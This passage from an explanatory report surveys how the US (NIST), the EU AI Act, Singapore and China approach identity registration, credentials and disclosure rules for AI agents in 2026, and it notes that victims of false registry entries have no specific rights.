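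The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, but the project was still only planned in November (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). In late October, NIST published the second post in a series on the subject, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). A separate AI Agent Standards Initiative began in February. Its three parts are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity (Paktiti, *Everything you should know about NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*). Doug Cossa, an American intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for identifying their own AI agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

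The EU's rule is the only one in the table with legal force. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. An agent that haggled with the workshop's owners by email would probably have to reveal that it was an AI, but it wouldn't have to reveal who sent it, what it was allowed to spend or how it had treated other shops. Otsuka and colleagues suggest that the digital identity wallets the EU requires for its citizens could later help people authorise agents, but the wallets' rules don't cover that yet.

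Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026, with principles on accountability, transparency, human oversight and data. An earlier document from its cybersecurity agency more specifically advises organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and give those agents short-lived credentials. Each organisation would keep its own registry, so a shop couldn't use it to look up an agent it doesn't know. HKU's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026) contrasts Singapore's bottom-up approach with China's top-down one.

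China has gone furthest towards a public registry. In May, three government bodies issued guidelines on agents, summarised in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In Sinocism's translation, the guidelines call for a system of standards that includes "trustworthy certification", and support mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare and transport. In June, the government released seven documents on how agents should connect to one another. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) cites state television's description of a unified identity system for all AI agents.

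In the system described in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), a registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues its credentials. The provider can later suspend, restore or revoke those credentials. Two agents must check each other's identity before they deal. The ministry's explanation doesn't mention a score, a history of past dealings or a way to appeal against a suspension.

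Companies do not have to follow the documents for now. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, written for European industry, classes them as guidance, but reports that the standards agency intends to make the identity codes mandatory after trials. Foreign agents might then need a Chinese code to operate in China. The agency has also ordered a mandatory standard on the security of agents (国家标准委, 2026). It allowed 18 months to write the standard, which should therefore be ready around the end of 2027. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent signed a voluntary pact whose promises include mechanisms for verifying agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

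None of these measures gives anyone rights against a record keeper, so the victim of a false entry has to rely on older laws written for individuals. Those laws may help a student in Berlin or Ohio, but a two-person start-up with the same error and far more orders at stake would have to ask the bureau for a voluntary correction or hire a lawyer.
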